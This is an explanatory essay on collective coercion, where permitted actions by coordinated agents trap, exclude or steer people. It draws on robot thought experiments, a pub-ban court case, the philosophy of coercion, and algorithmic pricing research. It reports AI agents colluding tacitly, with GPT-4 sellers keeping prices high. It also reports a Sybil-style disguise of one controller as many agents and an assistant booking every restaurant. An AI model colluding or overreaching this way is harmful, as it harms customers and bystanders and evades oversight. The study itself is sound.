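# Coercion by many coordinated agents whose individual actions are harmless

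## What does it mean for harmless actions to add up to coercion?

Collective coercion is pressure on a person from the combined permitted actions of several coordinated agents. Each agent follows its rules, but the person still ends up with no way out, no access to something, or only one choice worth taking. Economists, roboticists and traffic engineers have encountered parts of this problem, usually while working on something else. More recently, it has become a concern in AI safety.

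In an invented example, a person is in a room with three doors and some robots that are too heavy to push aside. The rules allow a robot to stand anywhere on the floor but forbid it to touch or threaten anyone. In version A, there are three robots, and each stands in a different doorway, so the person cannot leave. An inspector who checks each robot's log separately finds that each one stood where it was allowed to and touched nobody.

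Version B has six robots, two to a doorway, one behind the other. The person is as stuck as in version A, where any one robot could free them by rolling aside. In version B no single robot can do that, because its partner would still block the doorway. If each robot has its own operator, all six operators can truthfully say that moving their own robot would have made no difference.

If the rules were changed to ban standing in doorways, the robots could still trap the person by forming a tight ring around them in the middle of the floor, and each robot would again be following the rules.

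### Agents, permissions and options

An agent is anything that chooses its own actions, such as a program, robot, vehicle, person or firm. An action is permitted if it breaks none of the rules that apply to the agent taking it. A permitted action is not necessarily fair or decent.

The option set of the person in the room is the set of actions they can actually take at a given moment. Leaving by the north door isn't in it, because the person has no way of doing so, even though they still have the legal right. In *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, George, Guenov and colleagues (2026) count the options of people and robots moving around each other. They put everyone on a grid and give each agent seventeen moves: stay put, or go one to four steps in any of four directions. An agent's option set is the moves that remain after removing those that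 other agents make infeasible.

In one scene simulated by George and colleagues, a robot crosses the path of some pedestrians. The robot and one pedestrian each block the same two moves of a second pedestrian, who gets those moves back only if both of them halt. As in version B, George and colleagues say, this leaves a causal responsibility gap, meaning that the group caused the loss but no member did so on its own.

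A loss of options can only be identified against a baseline, the situation with which the person's actual options are compared. *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (2023), an earlier paper by George and three of the same colleagues, gives the example of someone at a dead end, who has few moves available even if nobody else has taken any away. The paper therefore compares a person's options with those they would have had if the other agent had acted as expected.

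Much of the argument about whether somebody has lost options is about which baseline to use. In the 2026 simulations, the baseline is standing still. That is reasonable for a street crossing but awkward for the room. Robots that rolled into the doorways yesterday and have not moved since match this baseline, so they count as having taken nothing away. If the baseline is an empty room, they have taken away three exits. But if a caretaker locks all three doors at six every evening, then at five past six the robots have taken nothing away on either baseline.

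### Trap, exclude, steer

The pressure comes in three forms. To trap someone is to leave them no exit, as the robots do. The everyday version happens at the kerb. A woman parks her car, and two neighbours who have fallen out with her agree to park as close as they can, one in front and one behind, both in legal spaces. She is going nowhere until one of them leaves. Had two strangers parked there by chance she would be equally stuck, but their actions would not have depended on one another, and it would be ordinary bad luck. (Coordination alone does not make a loss of options coercive, either; that takes a further test.)

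A well-documented case of exclusion, or denying someone access, comes from Haverhill, a small English town where about 22 licensed premises (sixteen pubs, the arts centre, and some sports and ex-servicemen's clubs) took part in a Pub Watch scheme. After an incident at one of the pubs in December 2006, the scheme banned Francis Boyle from all of them, and in 2008 it extended the ban by two years. Boyle said that he had been the victim in the incident and that the ban devastated his work, because he picked up leads by socialising. He went to the High Court and lost. In *Boyle, R (on the application of) v Haverhill Pub Watch & Ors* (2009), Judge Mackie reasoned that any licensee may turn away people they see as troublemakers, that licensees may organise their refusals together, and that the power behind a ban is only each member's own right to turn people away.

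This case resembles the doorway example, with landlords blocking the way, but they blocked it less completely. Members were free to ignore a ban, and two restaurants at the local cinema complex had declined to join. Boyle had far fewer places to go in the evening, but he still had some. It is also not obvious that he was wronged, since bar staff have an interest in keeping violent customers out, and the judge expressed no view on whether Boyle had had a fair hearing.

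Steering, a less obvious form of coercion, leaves a person one acceptable choice and lets them pick it. Suppose five colleagues need a day for a weekly meeting. Four of them want Thursday and agree on it over lunch. Each then rules out one other day, as anyone on the team may, so Thursday is the only weekday left. The fifth colleague collects her children on Thursdays. She can rearrange her family's week or miss every meeting, and nobody has told her to do either. Claims of steering are the easiest to make and the hardest to settle because the definition depends heavily on what counts as "acceptable", more than the other two depend on what counts as "exit" or "access".

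### Where the coordination comes from

Agents are coordinated when their actions depend on one another, even if they never talk to each other. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that two decisions can become correlated only if information passes between the systems that make them, and that with AI agents this may happen through a common cause instead of a message. Four sources of coordination cover most cases. Any of them can lead agents to block the same three doors, but they leave very different evidence.

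The simplest case is an agreement. The robots' owners, or the robots themselves, exchange messages and divide up the doors. Anyone who finds the messages has most of the proof. The law firm Goodwin (2026) observes that when firms use an algorithm merely to carry out a price-fixing conspiracy, the case fits comfortably within existing law because there is an identifiable agreement. *AI and collusion* (2026), from Britain's competition authority, the CMA, gives an example from 2016 in which two online poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to carry out the agreement.

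However, an agreement is not necessarily wrongful. In Australia, the NSW Government's *Removing and banning customers from licensed venues* recommends much the same approach that Haverhill's landlords took, and explains that each licensee agrees to use its own common-law right to refuse entry. An agreement can also be too loose to create a group that can be sued. When another man challenged the Pub Watch scheme in Buckingham, a deputy judge doubted that the scheme had any collective that could be called a decision-making body.

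When the robots have a common controller, one operator sends them all to their places. Blame is then fairly easy to assign, and an operator who runs all six robots cannot use the excuse from version B that moving one would have changed nothing. It is harder to find out that there is only one operator. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a single party that presents itself as many seemingly independent agents to evade competition enforcement and reputation systems. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack.

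Shared software is a harder case. Three owners who have never met might buy the same navigation package, which happens to park idle robots in the nearest free doorway. Goodwin's account of coordination through a common pricing algorithm describes competitors who use it "knowingly and intentionally", but these owners knew nothing about any coordination. The supplier then becomes the suspect, but may never have considered what three robots would do in one room.

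Some British shops already have a version of this arrangement. Facewatch sells them live facial recognition that alerts them to people on a watchlist. The ICO, the country's data protection regulator, describes a shared national watchlist as a key element of the service. A shop that acts on an alert is only deciding who may come in. The campaign group Big Brother Watch, which opposes the technology, reports in *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026) that over a year it was in contact with 21 innocent people whom shops using such technology had wrongly flagged. That figure doesn't measure how many of them were shut out of a whole high street, which matters more here.

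The remaining case is mutual adjustment, where each agent reacts to what the others do. For example, three robots might each aim to wait near an exit and keep clear of other robots. One takes the north door, another finds it occupied and goes east, and the last takes the only exit left. The robots exchange no messages, no one plans the result, and each robot could come from a different manufacturer. The best-known real example is tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high by reacting to one another without an agreement. Hammond and colleagues cite German petrol stations, where margins rose after the stations adopted pricing algorithms that adapt to competitors, among other factors. In such cases, an investigator has little evidence beyond the pattern of behaviour.

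Competition lawyers drew up a similar classification some years ago. *Algorithmic Pricing* (Huffman and Schmidt Kessen, 2022) describes four scenarios from the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke. In the first, an algorithm acts as a messenger that carries out an agreement between conspirators. In the second, it is the hub for a group of users who share the software. The last two, the predictable agent and the autonomous agent, are both cases of mutual adjustment. With predictable agents, firms choose programs that will react in a foreseeable way, and with autonomous agents, the programs arrive at high prices unaided. None of the four involves a common controller, presumably because a firm cannot collude with itself, but that distinction makes little difference to the person facing the agents.

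### How the problem reached AI research

Researchers had listed ways for groups of AI systems to fail before 2025, but that year's report by Hammond and colleagues gave the concern its current form. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation among AI systems, published it. The report's many contributors include people from universities and several large AI companies. Hammond and colleagues sort failures into three kinds: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to work together; and collusion, where agents cooperate but nobody else wants them to. Collusion bears most directly on the blocked doors.

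Collusion usually means secretive cooperation between some parties at the expense of others. Hammond and colleagues broaden the idea for AI. Developers need not intend the collusion, since a program may learn by itself that colluding is beneficial. It also need not be unlawful, because existing laws may not cover it. The line between explicit and tacit collusion may blur when the agents' ways of communicating are very different from ours.

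The report's section on coercion discusses threats, such as an AI system that extracts private information and threatens to reveal it. A rule against threatening people already covers such cases, but it would not stop the robots in the doorways, because they threaten no one.

The report's other relevant idea is emergent agency, meaning abilities or goals that a group has but no member shows alone. For example, a termite colony can build a mound that no single termite could. The report describes a hypothetical social network that runs several moderation bots, each built only to raise engagement or filter out unwanted posts. Together, the bots steer users' political views on a large scale.

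Collective coercion can occur without a group mind, new abilities or emergent goals. In Version A, three robots each block one of three doors, which leaves none open. Even a single agent can cause this kind of harm. In another of the report's examples, an AI assistant books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Each booking is permitted, but together they keep everyone else from eating out. Emergent goals would make the harm worse and harder to predict.

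Evidence for emergent goals was thin in 2025. Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents, or of any collective agency that posed an obvious risk. In *New Report*, the announcement that accompanied publication, the Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged that most of the dynamics in question had "not yet emerged".

Work from 2026 has strengthened the theory more than the evidence of actual harm. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) examines when it makes sense to treat a group as one agent, out of concern that simple systems might accidentally form a "super-agent". *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden goal that neither can reach alone. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) relays an experimental comparison between individual AI systems and organisations of several,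 all built from models trained to follow Anthropic's written principles for its Claude models. The organisations were better at business goals and worse on ethical criteria. The members' good conduct therefore did not fully carry over to the group, though a poor ethics score does not necessarily mean that anyone lost options.

Most of the detailed evidence therefore has to come from older fields, where researchers were mostly studying other questions. Economists who study pricing programs want to know whether customers pay too much. Their work shows how agents can coordinate without agreeing to, but overcharging customers is very different from trapping them. Roboticists build swarms to explore, carry and construct things, and have learned in the process how simple local rules can produce a closed ring. Traffic engineers study platoons, lines of vehicles that drive close together under linked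 automatic control, largely to save fuel and road space. They treat a driver's need to get through a platoon to reach an exit as a merging problem, if they consider it at all.

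## When is a loss of options coercion rather than bad luck?

Most philosophical work on coercion starts with one person threatening another. Some writers use the word for almost any infringement of a person's rights, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion uses a narrower sense that excludes such things as disapproval and wheedling. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave this narrower sense its best-known analysis in a 1969 essay.

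Suppose a room has one door, and the owner of a robot parked beside it tells the person inside that the robot will block the door all night unless they sign a contract. On Nozick's analysis, the owner must want to stop the person from refusing, and must tell them that a refusal will bring a consequence that makes refusing worse for them than signing. The person must believe this and sign, at least partly to avoid the night in the room. If they shrug and get out a book, the owner has only attempted coercion. (Critics have objected to this requirement of success, as E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* reports.)

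In the doorway example, the robots' behavior meets almost none of Nozick's conditions for coercion. Nobody tells the person anything or wants anything from them, and there is nothing they could do to comply. If those conditions are right, the person is stuck but has not been coerced.

### Worse off than what?

A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they don't comply, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do. We need a baseline to tell them apart, and Nozick considered both what would normally happen and what morality requires.

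The normal and moral baselines can give opposite answers. Suppose a slave-owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for some task. This is an offer compared with a normal morning, but a threat compared with what the slave is owed. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* discusses this case alongside another of Nozick's, in which a drug dealer who usually charges an addict $20 a dose now demands a disagreeable task as well. The proposal is a threat on the normal baseline, but on the moral baseline the addict loses nothing, since the dealer shouldn't be selling drugs at all. Nozick wanted to call both proposals threats, and suggested that when the baselines conflict we should use the one the recipient would prefer.

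In a 1987 book, Alan Wertheimer defended a moral baseline, under which a proposal is coercive if it would leave someone worse off than they have a right to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he held that other baselines are also useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue in the claim, although questions of wrongdoing and responsibility seem to need the moral one.

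A moral baseline helps with the case of the robots that rolled into the doorways yesterday. If the person has a right to leave the room, that person has lost an option, however long the robots have stood there.

If coercion depends on people's rights, we have to settle who has a right to what before we can say whether anyone has been coerced. In *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981), David Zimmerman objects that this order is backwards. We think coercion is wrong because it undermines freedom, but if "coercion" already means "wrongful pressure", we can't use it to explain why the pressure was wrong.

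### Surrounded by people acting within their rights

Nozick returned to the subject in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), his defence of a minimal state with strong property rights. In a footnote, he worries that if all roads were private, someone could buy the land around an enemy, who could then leave only by trespassing. Buying a right of exit beforehand would not solve the problem, because the exit has to lead somewhere, and enemies who buy widely enough can surround anyone. Nozick adds that a theory of liberty should not depend on everyone having a helicopter to escape in.

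Nozick's solution is a limit on property, adapted from John Locke. People may acquire unowned things only if this doesn't worsen the position of others who can no longer use them freely. The limit still applies each time the property is resold. Nozick imagines a buyer who secretly bids for a scarce substance from all its owners at once. Each owner sells believing that the others still have plenty. No single sale looks objectionable, but the buyer ends up with the whole supply, and Nozick holds that the sales together violate the limit. He also forbids owners to use their property to push others below the baseline, whether "in coordination with others or independently of them". So the surrounded man must be given a way out, as owners of landlocked property are in many legal systems.

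Nozick limits property rights only when they leave people worse off than they would be without private property, a baseline so low that he expects the limit to matter only in catastrophes and on desert islands. Above that baseline, he thinks people can choose voluntarily even when others' choices have left them few options. In his example, twenty-six women and twenty-six men all want to marry and agree on how desirable everyone is. They pair off from the most desirable down, until the last woman and the last man can choose only each other or the single life. Nozick says that they marry voluntarily, because everyone ahead of them was entitled to choose as they did. He says the same of a worker who must take a job or starve, provided that everyone else acted voluntarily and within their rights.

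This leaves no room for collective coercion by people who stay within their rights. If the neighbours' purchases leave someone with no exit, the neighbours have exceeded their property rights. If they have not, whatever the surrounded man does next is voluntary. The puzzle remains only because the rules that agents follow, such as a traffic code or a robot's operating limits, can permit things that a complete theory of rights would forbid.

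### Nowhere to be

*Homelessness and the Issue of Freedom* (Waldron 1991) extends the surrounded landowner's problem to homeless people. It begins with the truism that everything a person does has to be done somewhere. A private owner may decide who is allowed on their land. Suppose that all land were private and every owner turned a certain homeless man away. Each refusal would close only one place among millions, but together they would leave him nowhere he was allowed to be, and therefore nothing he was allowed to do.

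Streets, parks and other common land save people from this fate. But Waldron notes that American towns were increasingly forbidding sleeping, cooking and washing in public, on the theory that people do these things at home. There is usually no general law against sleeping, so to find out whether someone is free to sleep, we have to check each place where they might do it and see who can remove them. Waldron, who describes himself as a well-paid professor, lists his home, his office and whatever restaurant he is eating in as the private places where he can sleep or wash without asking.

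An inspector who looks only for general prohibitions would miss this loss of freedom, just as one who reads each robot's log separately would miss that the room is blocked. Waldron uses the narrow definition of freedom that defenders of property tend to favour, the absence of forcible interference. He argues that even if nobody is responsible for a person's homelessness, owners, guards and police still act deliberately when they drag the person away.

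But Waldron's claim is about unfreedom, and coercion by a group also requires coordination. A landowner in Maine and one in Oregon who would both turn the same man away have probably never heard of each other, and each would do it whatever the other did. Trespass law does not coordinate them as shared software might, because if it did, any two people who obey the same law would count as coordinated, and the term would no longer exclude anyone. The man with nowhere to go is better described as suffering a grave loss of freedom, and possibly an injustice, which becomes collective coercion if the shopkeepers on a street arrange to keep him moving.

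The political philosopher Christopher Essert has extended Waldron's argument. The Conversation's *Being homeless means not being free as Americans are supposed to be* explains that homeless people do sleep somewhere, but they must ask permission, hope that nobody notices, or seek forgiveness afterwards. They can lose these places whenever somebody objects, which makes them a poor substitute for a place they can count on.

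### Free one by one

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen described a case in which the loss of options appears only when we consider several people together. Ten people are in a locked room with one heavy key. Whoever picks it up can unlock the door and leave, but the other nine are then trapped. Each of the ten is free to leave as long as nobody else goes for the key, but they are not free to leave together.

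Cohen thought that workers under capitalism were in much the same position. A worker could escape by starting a small business, and there were more such openings than workers trying to take them, so each worker was free to leave the working class. But there weren't enough openings for all workers to leave. George Brenkert disputed the inference that spare openings made each worker free, and Cohen restated and defended that inference in *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?* (1985).

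Testing a group of agents by checking what one person can do may miss the limits they place on people collectively. Suppose a group of robots lets the first person through a doorway and then blocks it. A tester who is alone will get out and report that the exit works. When we describe people's options, we need to say whether each option would still be there if other people used it too.

### When no single action makes a difference

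In versions A and B of the doorway example, we can at least see which robots block which doors. Derek Parfit's harmless torturers, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), are a harder case. Vance (2025) retells it with a dial that sends electric current through an innocent person. One turn adds too little current for the victim to notice, but a thousand turns cause severe pain. If a thousand people turn the dial once each, every one of them can say that the victim would have felt no better without their turn.

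Parfit did not accept this as an excuse. He argued that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. Shelly Kagan instead wanted to condemn the individual act for its own effects. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan 2011) uses a rescue example to reject dividing the harm by the number of participants. Five people save twenty-five lives, though four would have been enough. If each gets credit for five lives, the unnecessary rescuer has a reason to stay with the group rather than go and save somebody else. Dividing the harm in version B would likewise assign each robot a sixth of an imprisonment, but that share doesn't measure the effect of moving one robot.

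Kagan's own answer depends on hidden thresholds. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time 25 are sold. Most purchases change nothing, but a shopper who doesn't know the count has a 1/25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to be raised and killed, which is an expected effect of one chicken. In general, if one of *n* acts triggers a total harm *B*, each act has an expected harm of *B*/*n*. If the agents share a total benefit *g* equally, each act brings its agent *g*/*n*. Whenever *B* is greater than *g*, the expected harm of each act is greater than its benefit to the agent.

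The torture machine doesn't seem to have a threshold, since the victim can never feel a single turn. Kagan argues that some turn must make a difference, because if no turn ever changed how the victim felt, a thousand turns couldn't either. Julia Nefsky, in a 2011 reply, found this argument too hasty. The case resembles the puzzle about the heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, and most people don't conclude that one particular grain does. She also denied that the expected harm must outweigh the benefit whenever there is a threshold. Nefsky calls all such cases "collective harm cases", though she concedes that the name is a little misleading.

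Nefsky's doubts matter less here than how coordination affects Kagan's argument. His shopper has to weigh the chance that her choice will make a difference, because she doesn't know what the other shoppers have done. The operators in version B may know what the others will do. If they have agreed that all six robots will stay put, each operator can be certain that moving one robot would open no door, so the expected effect of moving it is zero. Coordination makes the trap more reliable while giving each operator a better excuse. So a definition of collective coercion can't require that each agent made a difference, or even that each probably did.

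### A working test

These arguments suggest four conditions for collective coercion, with a fifth in dispute.

1. *Options lost.* The person can do less than they could in a stated baseline, or can do it only at a much greater cost.
2. *Joint causation.* The agents' combined actions produce the loss, and each agent in the group is needed in at least one combination that would be enough to produce it.
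3. *Coordination.* The agents' actions depend on one another.
4. *No individual breach.* Each action is permitted.
5. *Demand or purpose (disputed).* Somebody uses the loss of options to get the person to do something.

The wording about combinations covers version B, where one robot in each doorway is enough to trap the person. Each of the six robots is needed in at least one such combination. A seventh robot charging in the corner isn't needed in any, so it isn't part of the group, even if it belongs to the same fleet.

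Pressure is no less coercive when an agent breaks a rule. If one robot shoves the person back from the door, the person is still trapped, but an inspector can now point to an ordinary violation. The condition about individual breaches identifies the cases that existing rules miss.

Philosophers disagree most about whether coercion requires a demand or purpose. Friedrich Hayek thought of coercion as making one person's actions serve another person's will. On a view like this, idle robots can obstruct someone, and the people who tolerate it may be unjust, but the obstruction isn't coercion unless it comes with a demand. This view is attractive partly because coercion usually excuses what the coerced person does. We forgive a bank clerk for handing over money when a robber makes her do it. The person in the doorway example hasn't been made to do anything, so they have done nothing that needs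 an excuse.

Nozick's marriage example is another argument for requiring a purpose. The last two people have fewer options than everyone else because the other fifty have married. Those fifty made choices that depended on one another, and none of them broke a rule. If the baseline is a world in which the fifty are still single, their marriages meet every condition for coercion except the disputed requirement of a purpose. Yet it would be absurd to say that they coerced the last two into marrying. Requiring a purpose excludes this case because the fifty didn't marry in order to limit the last two's options.

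However, a person who can't get out is just as unfree when nobody intended to trap them. Scott Anderson, in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, distinguishes accounts that explain coercion by what changes for the person under pressure from accounts that focus on the one applying it. He observes that most work since 1969 takes the first approach. Even those accounts usually start from a demand backed by a threat, so they don't show that coercion can occur without a demand, but they do suggest that the demand isn't the only thing we care about.

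A group's purpose can also be hard to identify. Suppose a landlord rewards a fleet-management program whenever a tenant signs a new lease, and the program learns that tenants sign faster when delivery robots clutter the stairs. The robots aren't trying to get signatures, and the landlord may never have heard about the stairs, but the clutter continues because it gets leases signed. It therefore has a purpose if the word covers effects that explain why a behaviour persists, but it may not if a purpose must be somebody's intention. The narrower definition would give anyone who wanted to pressure tenants a reason to leave the details to software.

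It is best to record the purpose separately. When the first four conditions hold, there is collective coercion in the broad sense, which is reason enough to get the door open. When there is also a demand, the case is much closer to what Nozick meant by "coercion", and there is more reason to blame somebody. But anyone who uses the broad sense has to choose the baseline carefully, or the case of the newlyweds will count as coercion again. A moral baseline excludes their case because nobody was owed the chance to marry any of the other fifty, but it has the problem that Zimmerman pointed out.

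### A blocked exit, a refused service and a high price

Version A is an easy case of coercion if the three robots divided up the doors. The person had a right to leave and can't, the robots' positions jointly explain why, and no robot broke a rule. If each robot instead picks a door at random and ignores the others, they will still cover all three doors two times in nine, but the person's loss of options is then bad luck.

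One-way dependence is less clear. Suppose a stranger innocently parks close behind a woman's car, and a neighbour who dislikes her sees this and parks close in front. The neighbour's action depends on the stranger's, but not the other way round. It would be odd to call the two a coordinated group or to call the result bad luck. It is more natural to say that the neighbour used the stranger's car to coerce her, or at least trap her, and the test for groups doesn't help here.

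The Haverhill pub ban on Francis Boyle is a case of refused service. The landlords coordinated openly and acted within their rights, so the doubt is about whether he lost options, which depends on the baseline. Before the incident he could drink in any of the pubs, so on the normal baseline he lost a good deal. On the moral baseline, the answer depends on whether he caused the trouble, which he denied, because a violent customer has no claim to be served. The test can't settle whether he did, so an outsider who calls the ban coercive, or denies that it was, is relying on a view about what happened at the pub.

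The landlords' purpose is also uncertain. If the ban ends when the customer apologises, they are demanding an apology, but a fixed two-year ban looks more like protection or punishment. They may still hope that a fixed ban will improve his behaviour.

A high price is the most difficult of the three. If tacit collusion keeps several sellers' prices well above the competitive price, customers lose the option of buying at the lower price. But the lecture handout *Coercion* (2026) sets out Harry Frankfurt's objection to Nozick that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before without threatening them. The merchant is just making a poorer offer. If prices have been high for years, customers have lost nothing even relative to the normal baseline, and it is far from obvious that anyone has a moral right to the competitive price of a cinema ticket.

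Necessities are different, though it is hard to say exactly how. Joel Feinberg, another philosopher of law, measured coercive pressure by how much worse it would be to refuse a demand than to comply. By that measure, a diabetic is under more pressure to buy insulin at £5 than at £500, because buying at £5 is a bigger improvement on going without. So strong pressure to buy can't by itself show that a price is coercive. The customer also has to be worse off than the baseline. Even *Anarchy, State and Utopia* holds that the owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes. It allows a researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals to do so, because others are no worse off than if the drug did not exist.

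Neither example resolves the case of five sellers of an old drug whose prices gradually rise together. If patients can no longer afford the drug, the case comes close to exclusion. If they can afford it only by giving up their holidays, the sellers may have steered them into paying, or may only have overcharged them. Numerical measures of lost options can make the comparison more exact, but someone still has to decide how much a patient should be expected to sacrifice.

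## How do pricing programs raise prices without an agreement?

Sellers can raise prices together without ever speaking to each other. Each would gain in the short term by undercutting the rest, but in the standard account of tacit collusion, they hold back because the others would cut their prices in response. This account predates pricing programs, and it makes high prices the best-studied case of agents that coordinate only by reacting to one another.

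### A worked example

Two shops sell similar products that cost them 1 per unit. When a shop raises its price, it loses customers, some of them to its rival. In each round, a shop that charges *p* while its rival charges *q* sells 10 − 2*p* + *q* units and makes a profit of (*p* − 1)(10 − 2*p* + *q*).

If the rival charges *q*, the shop's most profitable price for a single round is (12 + *q*)/4. Each shop's price is the most profitable response to the other's only when both charge 4, so 4 is the competitive price. Each shop then sells 6 units and earns 18. If both charge the same price *p*, each earns (*p* − 1)(10 − *p*). This is highest at 5.5, so a single owner of both shops would charge 5.5 at each, and each would sell 4.5 units and earn 20.25.

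Suppose two shops can each charge only 4 or 5.5. If one drops to 4 while its rival stays at 5.5, it sells 7.5 units and earns 22.5, while the rival earns 13.5. In a single round, each shop earns more by charging 4 whatever its rival does, so both charge 4.

Now suppose the shops compete every week. Each charges 5.5 until one of them charges 4, and after that they all charge 4 permanently. A shop that undercuts earns 22.5 instead of 20.25 that week, a gain of 2.25, but earns 18 instead of 20.25 in every later week, a loss of 2.25 each time. If each week's earnings count half as much as the previous week's, the later losses add up to exactly 2.25, so undercutting gains the shop nothing. If future earnings count for more than that, undercutting loses money.

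Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give the general rule. Let *δ* be the weight of the next round relative to this one. Both sellers will keep to the high price if, for each of them, *δ* is at least

(undercutting profit − high-price profit) / (undercutting profit − competitive profit),

which here is 2.25/4.5, or 0.5. A shop that could choose any price would undercut to 4.375 instead and earn about 22.8, which raises the threshold slightly, to 0.53. Poor information raises it further. If the rival notices an undercut only half the time, the punishment is less certain, and the shops need a *δ* of at least two thirds.

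The shops send each other no messages, and each price is a permitted action. But the arithmetic shows only that high prices can last once both shops behave this way. Both charging 4 forever would be just as stable. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, call this body of theory "an existence theory, not a selection theory", so somebody has to run real programs to find out which outcome they reach.

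### Programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano and three colleagues did so in 2020, with pairs of programs that used a simple method called Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table with one number for every price it could charge in every situation, where a situation is the pair of prices from the last round. The number estimates how much the price will earn in the long run. After each round the program updates the entry for the price it has just used:

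new value = (1 − *α*) × old value + *α* × (profit this round + *δ* × best value available next round)

Here *α* sets how fast the program learns. It usually picks the price with the highest number, but early on it often picks a price at random to see what happens.

These programs reached prices above the competitive level even though nobody told them to cooperate. They learned a milder version of the shops' strategy. When one program cut its price, the other did too, and then both raised their prices back up over several rounds.

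Q-learning programs take a very long time to learn to keep prices high. To train them for their experiments, Keppo and colleagues ran each pair until its preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds, up to a limit of a billion rounds. No shop can experiment on its customers for that long, and Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, list the cost of training among the reasons for doubting that such programs matter in practice.

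Economists also dispute whether the programs were colluding at all. A program that stops experimenting too early may charge a high price because it never learned that a lower one would earn more. Two identical programs that always try the same prices at the same moment can also get stuck, because neither learns what it would gain by undercutting the other. Customers pay the same whether the programs are colluding or have failed to learn. But a seller whose program has failed to learn would profit from fixing it, so these high prices should be less durable than prices sustained by punishment.

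Ordinary learning programs often compete. Bichler and colleagues paired seven of them in a market where the cheaper seller takes every customer. The main exception was UCB, a method that favours prices whose payoff is still uncertain. Two copies of UCB stayed near the highest price allowed. In 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB, prices had reached the competitive range after ten million rounds.

### Language models as sellers

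A language model needs no such training period, because its general training already includes textbook economics. Fish and colleagues had OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 set prices in the simulated market from the 2020 experiment. In that market, a seller charging price *p* has a weight of exp((2 − *p*)/0.25), and its share of customers is that weight divided by 1 plus the sum of all sellers' weights. The 1 represents customers who buy nothing. With two sellers and a unit cost of 1, the competitive price is 1.47 and the price that maximises joint profit is about 1.93.

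Two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. After each round, each copy could see both prices, its own sales and profit, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or retaliation and no indication that the competitor was a program. The copies could communicate only through their prices.

Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that profit was what mattered. The other added a reminder that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions, but they were clearly higher without the reminder, and the sellers' combined profit in those runs came close to a monopolist's. The reminder added no new information, since copies that had not received it answered correctly when asked whether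 a lower price usually sells more. A shopkeeper could easily write either version without thinking of collusion.

The copies may have kept prices high because they expected to be punished for cutting them. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans mention a price war, though nearly all of those are about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues returned the runs to an early round, replaced a copy's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose a price again. Its price rose, on average, by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount. Removing the old notes may have had some effect of its own, but it can't explain why the two kinds of sentences moved the price in opposite directions.

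The prices themselves show much weaker punishment. With the profit-only instructions, a rival's price cut of 10 cents was associated with a cut of about 1 cent in the next round, which then faded. With the other version, the responding cut was about a fifth of a cent. A reaction that small would not stop either shop in the worked example from undercutting. But these runs contain only the price cuts that the copies happened to make, so they provide little evidence of how a copy would have responded to a large one.

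An August 2026 revision of the study reports that the results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

### High prices without punishment

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that prices can stay high when neither program punishes the other and both sellers are doing well for themselves.

The simplest market has two sellers with no costs and a buyer who will pay up to 1 and always chooses the cheaper seller. Competition pushes the price almost to zero. One seller first commits to a learning program with a "no-regret" guarantee. This means that, in the long run, the program earns at least about as much as the best single fixed price would have earned against the same rival. Such programs are standard and well regarded. The other seller then looks for the pricing strategy that earns the most against the program.

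Suppose the second seller draws a random price between 0 and 1 every round. A learner that charges *x* is the cheaper seller with probability 1 − *x*, so it earns *x*(1 − *x*) on average. This is highest when *x* is one half, so the learner settles on that price and earns an average of a quarter per round. The random seller makes the sale whenever it draws a price below one half, and it earns an average of an eighth per round. The buyer therefore pays three eighths on average, although the competitive price is close to zero.

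The random seller can't threaten anyone, because it would draw the same prices whatever the learner did. Its high draws make it worthwhile for the learner to charge a high price too, and the random seller can then undercut the learner across a wide range of prices.

A better mix of prices costs the buyer far more. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculated the best mix numerically for markets with up to 200 possible prices. With 100 possible prices, this mix makes every price from 0.36 to 0.98 almost equally profitable for the learner, with higher prices slightly more profitable. The buyer then pays about 2/*e*, or 0.74, of the monopoly price, and the two sellers earn about the same. The theorem guarantees much less, only some fixed fraction of the monopoly price. If the learner's program has a somewhat stronger guarantee, neither seller could earn noticeably more by switching to any other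 program.

When both sellers use common no-regret programs, however, prices fall to the competitive level. The harm appears only when a no-regret program is used against one that picks prices from a fixed list of odds, so an inspector who tested the first against a copy of itself, or examined the second alone, would miss it.

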